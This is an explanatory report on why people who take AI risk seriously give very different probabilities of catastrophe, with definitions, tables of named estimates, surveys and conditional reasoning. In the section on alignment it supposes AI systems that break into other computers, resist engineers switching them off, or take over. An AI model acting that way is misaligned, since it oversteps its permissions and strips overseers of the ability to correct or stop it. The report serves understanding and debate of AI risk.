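# Why people who take AI risk seriously give such different probabilities of catastrophe

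## What is being estimated, and by whom?

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is an informal term for someone's estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who take that danger seriously give figures from a few percent to near certainty. Each figure expresses a degree of belief, with no formula to produce it and no record of past cases to check it against. Even people who have read the same arguments give very different figures.

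In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021), then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated about a 5% chance that by 2070 AI systems seeking power against their designers' intentions will permanently disempower humanity, and that this will amount to an existential catastrophe. He derived the estimate from six premises, and in May 2022 he raised it to above 10%. A month later, in *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) argued that humanity is not on course to get even "a significant chance of there being any survivors" from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk.

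Carlsmith and Yudkowsky both think that people may soon build machines far more capable than themselves, that such machines would have reasons to seek power if their goals differed from ours, and that humans could permanently lose control. Yet in 2021 Carlsmith thought this disaster would probably not happen, while Yudkowsky thinks it is almost certain unless something changes. Ignorance of the other side does not explain the gap, because Carlsmith cites Yudkowsky's writing and thanks him for comments on how to define alignment.

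### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is probably a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and the risks of AI. Tyler wondered why people had so consistently overestimated the chance of the world ending from any cause, not only AI, and suggested that predictions of doom sell well. The expression remained insider shorthand until 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public, and reporters started asking researchers for their numbers.

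Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, told a podcast that there was perhaps a 10–20% chance of AI takeover with many or most humans dead. The headline of Al-Sibai's article, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, gave only the top of Christiano's range and changed "takeover" to "apocalypse".

The idea reached a far larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public post accusing the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Many readers took this as they would a warning from an airline's head of safety that a flight had a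 one-in-ten chance of crashing. Axios noted that people inside a laboratory can use the same 10% to express enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

Hinton, whose own figure is 10–20%, calls all estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe wild guesses and gut feelings, a remark that Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* repeats. The usual defence of numbers is that words are even vaguer. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an online explainer, points out that one self-described optimist may mean a risk below 1% and another a risk below 20%, and without numbers neither would notice the disagreement. Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, objects to the label rather than to probabilities. He complains that people use it for death by AI within five to ten years, within one or two centuries, shortly after AGI arrives, shortly after superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans)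 arrives, and for about ten other things. King is right about the ambiguity, but people keep using the term, so it is sensible to ask each time which event a speaker means.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe, takeover

*Extinction* is the simplest event and means that no humans remain. *Existential catastrophe* is broader. Carlsmith uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which covers both extinction and futures in which people survive but can never recover a good future. *AI takeover* means that AI systems that do not share human values end up governing the world, whether or not anyone dies.

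These events overlap heavily, and people slide between them in conversation. They still come apart:

- Extinction without takeover: a small group uses AI to design a pathogen, and the pathogen kills everyone. No AI system ever governs anything.
- Takeover without extinction: AI systems run the economy and the armies, and humans live on with no say. Carlsmith compares the position of chimpanzees, who still exist although they have no power over what humans do with the planet. In April 2023 Christiano thought a takeover about twice as likely as a takeover that kills most people (22% against 11%).
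- Existential catastrophe with neither: a human dictatorship uses obedient AI to make itself permanent.

Whether every takeover counts as an existential catastrophe is a further judgment. Carlsmith makes it a separate premise and says he does not assume it is always right for humans to keep power. He is concerned with disempowerment that AI systems impose on people who have lost control of them.

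The phrase "long-term potential" is also ambiguous. A commenter on the LessWrong post *taboo p doom* observed that losing it could describe both a civilisation that can never regain its present technology and one that flourishes across our whole galaxy but misses the rest of the reachable universe. Most people would consider the galactic outcome a great success, but anyone who counts it as a loss will report a higher p(doom) than someone who expects the same future and doesn't. The same commenter noted that "the probability of doom" can also suggest the probability that we are already doomed whatever anyone does, which speakers seldom mean but listeners may well infer.

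### Alignment, timelines and takeoff

*Alignment* is the task of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend, and *misalignment* is the failure to do so. A misaligned system competently pursues the wrong goal, like an employee who steals from the company. A system that pursues the intended goal but makes mistakes has a problem of competence instead, as in Carlsmith's example of a trading system that tries to make money but misjudges a stock.

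Most misalignment would not threaten humanity's survival. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, supplies only one of the two towns it should. People in the town without power may suffer badly, but humanity would survive. The danger grows if the same system starts breaking into other computers to improve its calculations, or resists engineers trying to switch it off. This is *power-seeking*, which means acting to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom from correction as a means to other goals. Proponents expect it because power helps with almost any goal. They call this idea instrumental convergence, and their arguments rely heavily on it. Carlsmith states it as a hypothesis about what happens "in general and by default". Yudkowsky opens his essay by assuming that his readers already know why it is true.

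The two also use "alignment" for different standards of success. Carlsmith asks whether a system ever behaves in misaligned ways. Yudkowsky asks for far less: he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he counts the problem as solved if anybody survives. This makes the disagreement deeper than it first looks. Someone who sets so low a bar ought, other things equal, to expect failure less often, and Yudkowsky expects it more. (He does not call the problem unsolvable. Given a century and unlimited retries, he thinks, ordinary science would crack it.)

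*Timelines* are a person's expectations about when AI of a stated capability will exist. They affect any estimate that has a deadline. Carlsmith's estimate covers the period up to 2070, so a reader who expected the dangerous systems only in 2100, but otherwise agreed with him, would have to give a probability close to zero.

*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. A fast takeoff lasts days to months and a slow one lasts years. People often use the word to imply more than this. Carlsmith separates five ideas: speed itself, a sudden break with past trends, the concentration of power in one group's hands, a feedback loop in which AI accelerates AI research, and a single system rewriting itself. He thinks serious risk can arise without any of them, but speed still matters to him because a faster takeoff leaves people less time to learn from *warning shots*,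 harmful but recoverable failures that alert them to the larger danger.

Finally, some estimates are *conditional*, meaning they assume that something else happens first. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives this century, a 40% chance of catastrophe if it does, and no chance of an AI catastrophe otherwise. She can honestly answer 40%, her conditional estimate, or 20%, her unconditional one (0.5 × 0.4). In his statement on joining OpenAI's board in September 2026, which Axios quoted, Christiano said he expects a permanent loss of control *if* people build superintelligence and *if* they do so without more robust alignment than they have now. He added that most people "could" die in that event, which is a weaker claim about a different outcome. Turning the statement into a p(doom) requires probabilities for both conditions, which Christiano did not offer there.

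### Who counts as a proponent

In this report, a *proponent* is someone who argues that existential catastrophe from AI is a serious possibility, whatever probability they give it. The term covers both Carlsmith, whose estimate is 5%, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has put the probability at 99.99%.

Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks AI poses no serious danger to put a number on. Axios reports that he called any guess a wild one and p(doom) "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Hinton, who accepts the basic worry, also speaks of wild guesses, so distrust of the numbers does not set LeCun apart. Comparing LeCun with Yudkowsky would mostly show why some people accept that worry and others reject it. The wide disagreement among people who accept it is odder and harder to explain, so sceptics like LeCun appear only as a comparison group.

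The border is fuzzy, since no particular percentage makes a possibility serious. Yudkowsky wrote in an early online exchange that if somebody could show the risk was under 1%, he would set AI aside until people had dealt with likelier dangers. Carlsmith's 5% is well above that rough floor.

### Odds and log-odds

Percentages are poorly suited to comparing estimates near 0% or 100%, so several arguments about p(doom) use odds instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, p/(1 − p). A 20% chance is therefore odds of 1 to 4, and someone who believes it should be willing to risk $4 to win $1 by betting against the event.

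Odds make it easy to calculate the effect of new evidence. Under Bayes' rule, a finding multiplies a person's odds of catastrophe by how likely the finding would be if catastrophe were coming, divided by how likely it would be if catastrophe were not. Suppose Anna and Ben both learn of a finding that is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming. Anna starts at 5%, or 1 to 19, and moves to 2 to 19, or about 9.5%. Ben starts at 95%, or 19 to 1, and moves to 38 to 1, or about 97.4%. Both have doubled their odds, but Anna has moved nearly twice as far as Ben in percentage points.

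*Log-odds* are the logarithm of the odds, and they turn the multiplication into addition. In base 2, Anna starts at about −4.25 and Ben at about +4.25, and the finding adds 1 to each. They start 8.5 apart, so Anna would need eight or nine independent findings of that strength to reach Ben's starting point. Hearing one argument from eight people does not count as eight independent findings.

The log-odds scale also widens differences near 0% and 100%. Probabilities of 99% and 99.99% differ by less than one percentage point, but their odds differ by a factor of about 100, a wider gap than the one between 5% and 80%. Yudkowsky has used log-odds to value safety work for this reason. A tiny chance of survival can double and still round to 0%, but the doubling adds about one unit on a base-2 log-odds scale.

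### Theory and detail

Two people can disagree about a prediction while holding the same theory. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, offered a way to describe this around 1970. He argued that scientists work within research programmes. Each programme has a *hard core* of defining claims that its members refuse to give up, and a surrounding belt of *auxiliary assumptions* that connect the core to predictions and that members may revise. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the path they had calculated with Newton's laws. They kept the laws and gave up the assumption that they knew of every planet. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune close to Le Verrier's position. Mercury's orbit also differed from the predicted one, and Le Verrier later proposed another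 unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain it, but nobody ever found it. In 1915 Einstein accounted for Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity, which replaced the Newtonian core.

People can disagree because they hold different theories or because they fill in the details of the same theory differently. A follower of Newton and a follower of Einstein disagreed about gravity itself, while two astronomers who disagreed in 1845 about whether an eighth planet existed could both accept Newton's theory. The gap between 5% and near certainty could reflect either kind of disagreement about what advanced AI would do. It could also arise partly because people answered different questions, since one may have estimated the chance of extinction by 2070 and another the chance of catastrophe once superintelligence exists.

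## What probabilities have proponents stated?

Many proponents besides Carlsmith and Yudkowsky have given a probability or explained why they won't, and several websites collect their answers. One is the *List of p(doom) values* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause the development of the most powerful AI systems. It ranks the estimates from highest to lowest, with Yampolskiy's first and LeCun's close to last, and includes the risks of Russian roulette, a gunshot wound to the chest and a year of weekly BASE jumping for comparison. PauseAI warns that many of the estimates don't specify a time frame.

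*Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, is more useful for comparison because it lists which event each person was estimating and where the estimate first appeared. AI Impacts last edited the page in December 2023 and describes it as an early draft that may contain errors. The group also notes that several people on the page, including Carlsmith and Christiano, called their estimates quick guesses or said the numbers vary from day to day.

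Yudkowsky has a collection too, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. It is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The page consists mostly of direct quotations, which is an advantage, but Yudkowsky and Soares picked them to show how worried experts are. For example, they include Hinton's remark that the risk is over 50% but leave out the 10–20% he has given elsewhere.

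### Hubinger and Christiano in late 2026

Some of the most prominent estimates are newer than any of these lists. Hubinger posted his estimate of over 10% on X on 9 September 2026, and CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quoted the post at length. He was talking about future systems, and according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, he called the risk from existing models low.

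Christiano gave three different probabilities within a week that November. On the 10th he opened the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, by telling the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). He also said in the lectures that the chance of a takeover was roughly 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, transcript).

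He also gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year misalignment would stop people from going about life normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*). This estimate has a much closer deadline and covers a wider event, which could happen without a successful takeover.

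Christiano gave the third figure on a podcast on the 16th, saying that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) turned this into a point estimate, but Christiano's wording is looser. On the log-odds scale, the midpoint between 1% and 10% is a little over 3%, so even the 4% he had given in September for a one-year period, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), is closer to 10% than to 1%.

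Summaries of the podcast also differ about what the figure assumes. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) describes it as a risk of more than 10% if developers do not slow down significantly. But in the passage Zvi quotes, Christiano says moving at full speed without precautions would mean "significantly more" than 10%, so his lower figure seems to allow for some chance that developers do slow down.

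### The latest figures

The table lists the most recent dated statement available for each person, from lowest to highest probability. A dash means the recorded statement includes no deadline or condition.

| Person and date | Event | Deadline | Condition | Figure | Where the person said it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rohin Shah, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | – | – | 5% | Podcast interview, listed by AI Impacts |
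| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | – | Nearer 10% than 1% | Podcast interview, quoted by Constantin |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 2120 | – | 10% | His own book, listed by AI Impacts |
| Joseph Carlsmith, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | – | Over 10% | Update to his own report, listed by AI Impacts |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | – | Over 10% | Post on X, quoted by CBS News |
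| Geoffrey Hinton, 2024 | Existential threat from AI | – | – | Over 50% as a personal estimate; 10–20% elsewhere | Public remarks, from If Anyone Builds It and Axios |
| Katja Grace, 2023 | Bad future because AI agents with bad goals control cognitive labour | – | – | 19% | Her own essay, listed by AI Impacts |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | – | – | About 20% | Interview, quoted on If Anyone Builds It |
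| Will MacAskill, 2025 | AI takeover | – | – | 1–40% | His own written summary of his view |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | – | – | 25% | Interview with Axios |
| Buck Shlegeris, 2023 | AI coup | – | – | 25% | His own talk, listed by AI Impacts |
| Eli Lifland, 2022 | Misaligned AI takeover | End of the century | – | 35% | His own essay, listed by AI Impacts |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2023 | "AI doom" | – | – | 70% | Own words, quoted on If Anyone Builds It |
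| Nate Soares, 2021 | Same event as Carlsmith | 2070 | – | 77% | Comments on Carlsmith's report, listed by AI Impacts |
| Andrew Critch, 2023 | Humanity does not survive | 50 years | – | 80% | His own post, listed by AI Impacts |
| Roman Yampolskiy, undated | "Doom", with no agreed definition | – | – | 99.99% | Second-hand; first in the ranking by PauseAI |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2022 and later | Everyone dies | – | Humanity stays on its present course | No number | *AGI Ruin* and the book's website |

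The order of the rows is only a rough guide to who is most worried. Christiano and Ord are next to each other, but Christiano's estimate covers one year and Ord's covers a century. Many of the estimates are also several years old, and Shah's 5% predates ChatGPT, so the dates matter as much as the figures.

Critch and Shah have also given conditional figures, which are easy to mistake for their overall views. Critch raises his estimate from 80% to over 90% if there is no major international effort to regulate AI. In 2021 Shah put the chance of extinction at 33–70% if nobody tried to address the problem.

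### People who avoid a single number

AI Impacts lists Yudkowsky at about 100%, but this is the compilers' interpretation of *AGI Ruin*. Hinton once attributed 99.999% to him. The book's website rejects that figure, saying that "five nines would constitute an insane degree of confidence". A probability that high would leave almost no room for error in his reasoning.

Yudkowsky and Soares now object to giving any single p(doom), so Soares's 77% is best read as his view in 2021. On their website, they call the practice "defeatist" because the outcome depends on what society chooses to do. One person may give a high number because she thinks the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because he thinks it could but won't. If listeners assume that a high number always means the world can't prevent a catastrophe, a preventable one may start to look inevitable. Yudkowsky and Soares would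 prefer that people give several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society.

They are right that giving a probability of catastrophe for each possible response would tell a listener more, but the page doesn't give those probabilities. The title of their book implies that catastrophe is nearly certain if superintelligence is built. They leave out the chance that governments will stop it from being built.

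Others have given very wide ranges. In 2023, Jan Leike, who co-leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with an interviewer's suggestion of between 10% and 90%. MacAskill, a philosopher, described the risk of takeover as "high, but not extremely high" and gave 1–40% as an example. The odds at the top of his range are 66 times those at the bottom, yet the range still excludes the estimates of Kokotajlo and everyone below him in the table.

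Yampolskiy's 99.99% is extremely precise, but people usually quote it without the event or the deadline needed to interpret it.

Bengio, unusually, explained how he reached his estimate of 20%. He told Australia's ABC in July 2023 that he saw a 50% chance of AI reaching human-level ability within a decade. He thought it more likely than not that AI systems, or people using them, would then attack humanity on a large scale, and he put the chance of holding off such attacks at perhaps 50%. Multiplying these guesses gives between 12.5% and 25%. The estimate includes deliberate misuse as well as misalignment, so it isn't an estimate of AI takeover alone.

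### Where the figures cluster

Eleven of the seventeen people in the table have given figures between 5% and 35%, counting Hinton's lower figure, and MacAskill's range covers the same span. Kokotajlo, Soares, Critch, Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky have given much higher figures. Only Hinton's personal estimate falls between 40% and 70%.

The table seems to show two camps with nothing in between partly because of who was included. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (Shlegeris and Greenblatt), Ryan Greenblatt gives 35% for a misaligned AI takeover and 50% for any catastrophic failure along the way, including humans seizing power. Emad Mostaque, the founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, also said 50% in 2024.

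The gap also shrinks on the log-odds scale. In base 2, Lifland's 35% and Kokotajlo's 70% are about two units apart, while Shah's 5% is more than three units below Lifland's figure. Lifland therefore differs more from Shah than from Kokotajlo, even though he and Shah both appear to belong to the moderate cluster. Yampolskiy is the outlier, with a figure more than eleven units above Critch's.

People at the same institution often give similar figures. Yudkowsky and Soares are both at MIRI. Shlegeris gives 25% for takeover and Greenblatt gives 35%, and both work at Redwood Research, which studies ways to keep untrusted AI systems under control. At Anthropic, chief executive Amodei gives 25% and Hubinger gives over 10%, though for different events.

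There are plenty of exceptions. Lifland and Kokotajlo work together at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, but the odds implied by their published figures differ by a factor of more than four. Some people outside MIRI also give high estimates. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom) was over 80%.

### The 2021 survey of safety researchers

Seventeen well-known people might disagree more than their colleagues do, since strong opinions help make a person well known. A broader survey offers a check. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI passed the questions on to their colleagues.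 Forty-four people (about 38%) replied, and none named DeepMind as their employer.

Bensinger asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be drastically less than it could have been:

1. because humanity did not do enough technical AI safety research; or
2. because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

For the first question he had a demanding comparison in mind. Respondents were to imagine a similar world that made a huge effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working on safety for the equivalent of 200 years before AGI arrived. The mean answer was about 30% and the median 20%. On the second question the mean was about 40% and the median 30%, with large differences between groups:

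| Respondents, second question | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40% | 30% |
| MIRI | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| No affiliation given | 45% | 35% |
| Everyone except MIRI and those with no affiliation given | 28% | 26% |

Answers to the second question ranged from 2% or lower to about 95% or higher. One respondent answered 2%. The upper figure comes from the five respondents who named MIRI as their affiliation. Their median was 70% and their mean was 80%, so three of them must have answered 70% or less and the other two must have averaged at least 95%. Fame therefore doesn't explain the spread, since people who do this research for a living were about as far apart as the public figures.

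Some of that spread comes from how people read the questions. One respondent answered 50% to the second question but thought the answer would be about 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Another wasn't sure whether "drastically less" included a wonderful future that could have been better still, and gave a number between the answers for the two readings.

The results surprised Bensinger, who works in the field. He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of these organisations would put more than 10% on something close to the first question. Only 11 of the 19 respondents who fitted that description (58%) did.

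A second survey of AI safety and governance researchers, from about the same time, produced lower numbers. Its 75 respondents gave a mean probability of 23% and a median of 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time. This is odd because the survey's question included misuse by humans, so the answers should have been higher than those to Bensinger's second question.

The choice of respondents probably explains part of the difference. Five of the 27 people who gave Bensinger an affiliation worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the other survey. The answer format may also have mattered. Bensinger let people write any probability, while the other survey offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look more normal. Because the samples were so small and the questions so different, neither average reliably measures what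 the field believed, and both are now more than five years old.

### Who publishes a number

People who publish a p(doom) are not a random sample of those who have thought about the subject, and this pushes the published numbers up. Most of the people in the table work on AI risk or speak about it often. Someone who studied the arguments and settled on 0.1% would probably have gone to work on something else, and reporters would not ask them for an estimate.

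Social pressure may lower the probabilities people state. Bensinger suggested that a person who calls a risk unlikely but worth worrying about sounds like a sober scientist, while one who calls it likely sounds like a crackpot. Pessimists may also keep quiet for fear of starting a panic. One participant in the online discussion of his survey had noticed themselves giving unusually low probabilities for the early arrival of transformative AI to people who might be put off by high ones.

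The evidence that people give higher probabilities when they are anonymous is mixed. Michael Aird, who kept a database of published estimates, ranked the results of Bensinger's anonymous survey around fourth-highest of some fifteen, which fits that explanation. But three other anonymous surveys had produced notably lower averages than Bensinger's, and embarrassment about high numbers can't explain the difference.

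Interviewers and editors also select which estimates to publicize. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and largely shares Yudkowsky's outlook, puts his guests' numbers in his episode titles. *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* features Alex Turner, who thinks technical alignment research is going better than expected. *Dr. Mike Israetel Returns to Debate* (Shapira, 2026) refers to another episode, whose title gives the researcher Steven Byrnes a p(doom) of 90% "on the Trajectory to ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence. A list that keeps the 90% and drops the rest of the title may turn a conditional estimate into an unconditional one.

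Some of the people who give estimates also build or fund AI systems, and the chart in Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* marks them with a dot. The compilers call this an observation about professional constraints and don't accuse anyone of dishonesty. It is hard to know which way to correct for a financial stake. Axios reported that when Hubinger posted his estimate weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, some people called it a disastrous gaffe and others suspected a marketing ploy.

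## How much of the spread comes from answering different questions?

Lists of estimates rank people as if they had all answered the same question. The 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *Why I Am Not As Much Of A Doomer* lists estimates from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to over 90% for Yudkowsky. It marks only Holden Karnofsky's 50% as an answer to "a somewhat related question", but Aaronson's 2% was also for an unusually narrow event. According to AI Impacts, he was estimating the chance that the race to build generative AI, which he dates from 2016 or 2017, will play a central causal role in human extinction. Someone who agreed with Aaronson about everything but was estimating the chance of AI takeover could have given a much higher number.

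The effect of the question is easier to see when one person answers several questions at the same time. Comparing two people can't isolate that effect, because the people differ as well.

### Christiano's three answers

In April 2023 Christiano had quoted a few numbers on a podcast and seen people misinterpret them. He responded by writing out his answers to several versions of the question. Christiano (2023), in *My views on “doom”*, gave three main figures:

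- **AI takeover: 22%.** This includes 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build. The other 7% is for cases where those systems don't take over but build smarter ones, and a takeover follows later.
- **Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI: 20%.** By "powerful" he means able to make human labour obsolete. He attributes 11% to a takeover and 9% to other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism.
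- **Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same ten years: 46%.** He adds the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths without a takeover, and 15% for other kinds of ruin, such as a permanent dystopia or people driving themselves crazy.

The three figures overlap, so adding them would count some futures two or three times. A future in which AI systems take over and kill most people belongs to all three. Splitting the possibilities so that each future appears only once gives this:

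| | Most humans die within ten years | Most humans survive the ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% |
| No takeover, but a ruined future | 9% | 15% |
| No takeover and no ruined future | – | 54% |

The top row adds up to the 22% for takeover, the first column adds up to the 20% for most humans dying, and everything except the 54% adds up to the 46%. The split is approximate. One commenter pointed out that the 11% covers only deaths in the first ten years, so some of the people in the top right cell might die later. Christiano replied that almost all of his takeover probability falls within those ten years, and that his views weren't precise enough to draw the distinction.

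Someone who asked Christiano for his p(doom) that day could therefore have heard 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, and each would have been an honest answer. The odds at 46% are about seven times the odds at 11%, a gap of nearly three units on the base-2 log-odds scale. That is almost as large as the gap between Shah's 5% and Lifland's 35%. More than half of the 46% comes from outcomes without an AI takeover.

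Lists of these numbers include only some of them. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares quote the 20% and the 46% but not the 22%. AI Impacts lists 10%, from 2019, as Christiano's most recent figure, although the group last edited the page months after his post. That 10% is the share of the future's value he expects to be lost because people fail to align AI, not a probability. It could mean a 10% chance of losing everything or a 20% chance of losing half.

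Christiano also had a reason for starting with a low estimate that fits this measure better than it fits a question about takeover. As Shah summarised it in *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, very few things can each reduce the expected value of the future by 10%, because otherwise no value would be left. (Ten independent reductions of that size would leave about a third.) Any particular candidate, including AI, is therefore unlikely to be one of them without a good argument that it is.

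One commenter on the 2023 post gave 80–90% as his own answer to the question Christiano had answered with 46%. He had thought Christiano's answer was closer to 20% than to 50%, and wrote that they disagreed less than he had supposed. In base-2 log-odds, the middle of his range is 4.5 units from 20% but only 2.7 from 46%, so about two fifths of the disagreement he had imagined came from misunderstanding what Christiano was estimating.

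### Other people's definitions of doom

The choice of event can matter even more than it does for Christiano. AI Impacts reproduces the forecaster Peter Wildeford's probabilities for what might happen by 2100, which he has since revised. He put the total existential risk from AI at about 25%. Just over half of that is a 13% chance that a rogue AI system gains control of the world without killing everyone. Another 7% is the chance that AI broadly shares human values but people still create a catastrophe by abusing animals or digital minds, and about 4% is the chance that a group of humans uses AI to take over. Human extinction caused by AI accounts for only 1.2 percentage points. Wildeford could have called his p(doom) 25% or 1.2%, and the odds differ by a factor of nearly 30.

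One forum poster cut his p(doom) from 80% to 20–40% within a week. He explained that he had narrowed his definition of doom and did not think AI was any less dangerous than before. He had been counting every outcome he really didn't want, including a future in which a few people own all the AI and nobody can overthrow them, but then decided to count only the end of humanity.

An interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, for the probability that she would die from AI before 2100, and she said around 20%. Yudkowsky and Soares include her answer in their list. But this probability can differ from the probability that AI kills everyone, because AI could kill Krakovna in a disaster that spares most of humanity, or she could die of something else before AI kills everyone.

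A person's estimates can also differ from year to year because the question changed. AI Impacts lists a 2020 estimate from Shlegeris of 50% for existential risk from AI and a 2023 estimate of 25% for an AI coup, so he may have become more optimistic or may only have answered a narrower question. Grace gave 7% in 2022 for AI destroying the world and 19% in 2023 for bad AI agents controlling cognitive labour, so the higher figure may not mean that she became more pessimistic.

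### Estimates that assume an amount of effort

Two people who agree on the event may still assume different things about what happens first. Ord's 10% is unconditional, but in an interview he gave a 20% chance that humanity would fail to survive and stay in charge of its future if people create something more intelligent than themselves this century. The two figures are consistent if he had the same outcome in mind both times and thinks there is about a 50% chance that people will create such a thing. In that case, the estimates differ only because one is conditional.

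Assumptions about effort have a larger effect. Christiano said that his 2023 figures already accounted for people doing their best to prevent a catastrophe. In the comments, he put the chance that human-built systems take over at about 50% if no one tried to avoid it, compared with his unconditional 15%. If that neglect continued indefinitely and nothing else went wrong, he put the chance of an eventual takeover at perhaps 80–90%.

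Christiano's overall estimate is 22%, but his estimate under a particular condition is 80–90%. These estimates are consistent because they answer different questions. The gap between 22% and the middle of the higher range is more than four bits in log-odds, about half the distance between 5% and 95%. Quoting the 80–90% without its condition would make his view look close to Critch's.

"No effort" is hard to define, and Christiano doubted that the idea was fully coherent. Even if no one mentioned takeover, companies would want products that do as customers ask, and it isn't obvious whether their work on that should count as effort. In 2019 Shah gave a 10% chance that things with AI would go badly without additional safety research by longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future. His 2021 estimate of 33–70% assumed that nobody at all tried to address the problem. Both might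 be described as his estimate "without intervention", although the first excluded only one small community's work and the second excluded everyone's.

A longer exchange under Christiano's post had a similar problem. A commenter put the chance of extinction, takeover or disempowerment at 95% or more if AI governance is absent or mostly ineffective. Christiano compared this with his own 50% and concluded that they really disagreed. The commenter then explained that he was assuming people's efforts turn out to be insufficient, however dangerous AI proves to be, not that nobody makes an effort. Even an optimist could accept 95% on that condition, because it already assumes the precautions fail. The two did disagree about how hard alignment is, but the gap between 50% and 95% was a poor measure of that disagreement.

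Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, avoided some of this confusion in 2019 by giving a range for each level of effort. AI Impacts describes his event, rather loosely, as AI causing "a significant risk of harm":

| Safety effort | Gleave's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 60–70% |
| Median | 30–40% |
| Best case | 10–20% |

The midpoints of the top and bottom ranges in Gleave's table are as far apart in log-odds as Shah's and Lifland's estimates. Most of the apparent disagreement between a worried person and a relaxed one could arise because the worried person imagined no effort and the relaxed one imagined the best case.

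One conditional figure and one overall figure are much less informative. Critch's estimate, for example, is 80%, rising to over 90% without a major international effort to regulate AI. If we treat the second figure as exactly 90% and he gives such an effort a 50% chance of happening, his estimate with the effort must be 70%, since the average of 70% and 90% is 80%. If he gives it only a 20% chance, that estimate must be 40%. So his published numbers are consistent with thinking that regulation is fairly likely but wouldn't help much, or that it is unlikely but would help a great deal.

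Yudkowsky would rather ask people to name the minimum policy they think would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* objected that some probability of extinction remains under any policy. Anyone who answers Yudkowsky's question therefore still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and two people with identical beliefs may name different policies because one is more cautious. Ord reportedly prefers unconditional estimates because people usually can't tell exactly what they are conditioning on. This makes sense for comparing people, since everyone is then forecasting the same world, although each estimate includes an unstated forecast of human effort.

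### Hinton's two numbers

People can also mean different things by "my probability". They may mean their *own view*, which comes from their reasoning alone, or their *adjusted view*, which also gives weight to others who disagree.

Hinton has given two estimates. His personal estimate was over 50%, but he added, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less." He then offered 10–20% as a plausible figure that takes into account the opinions of everybody he knows.

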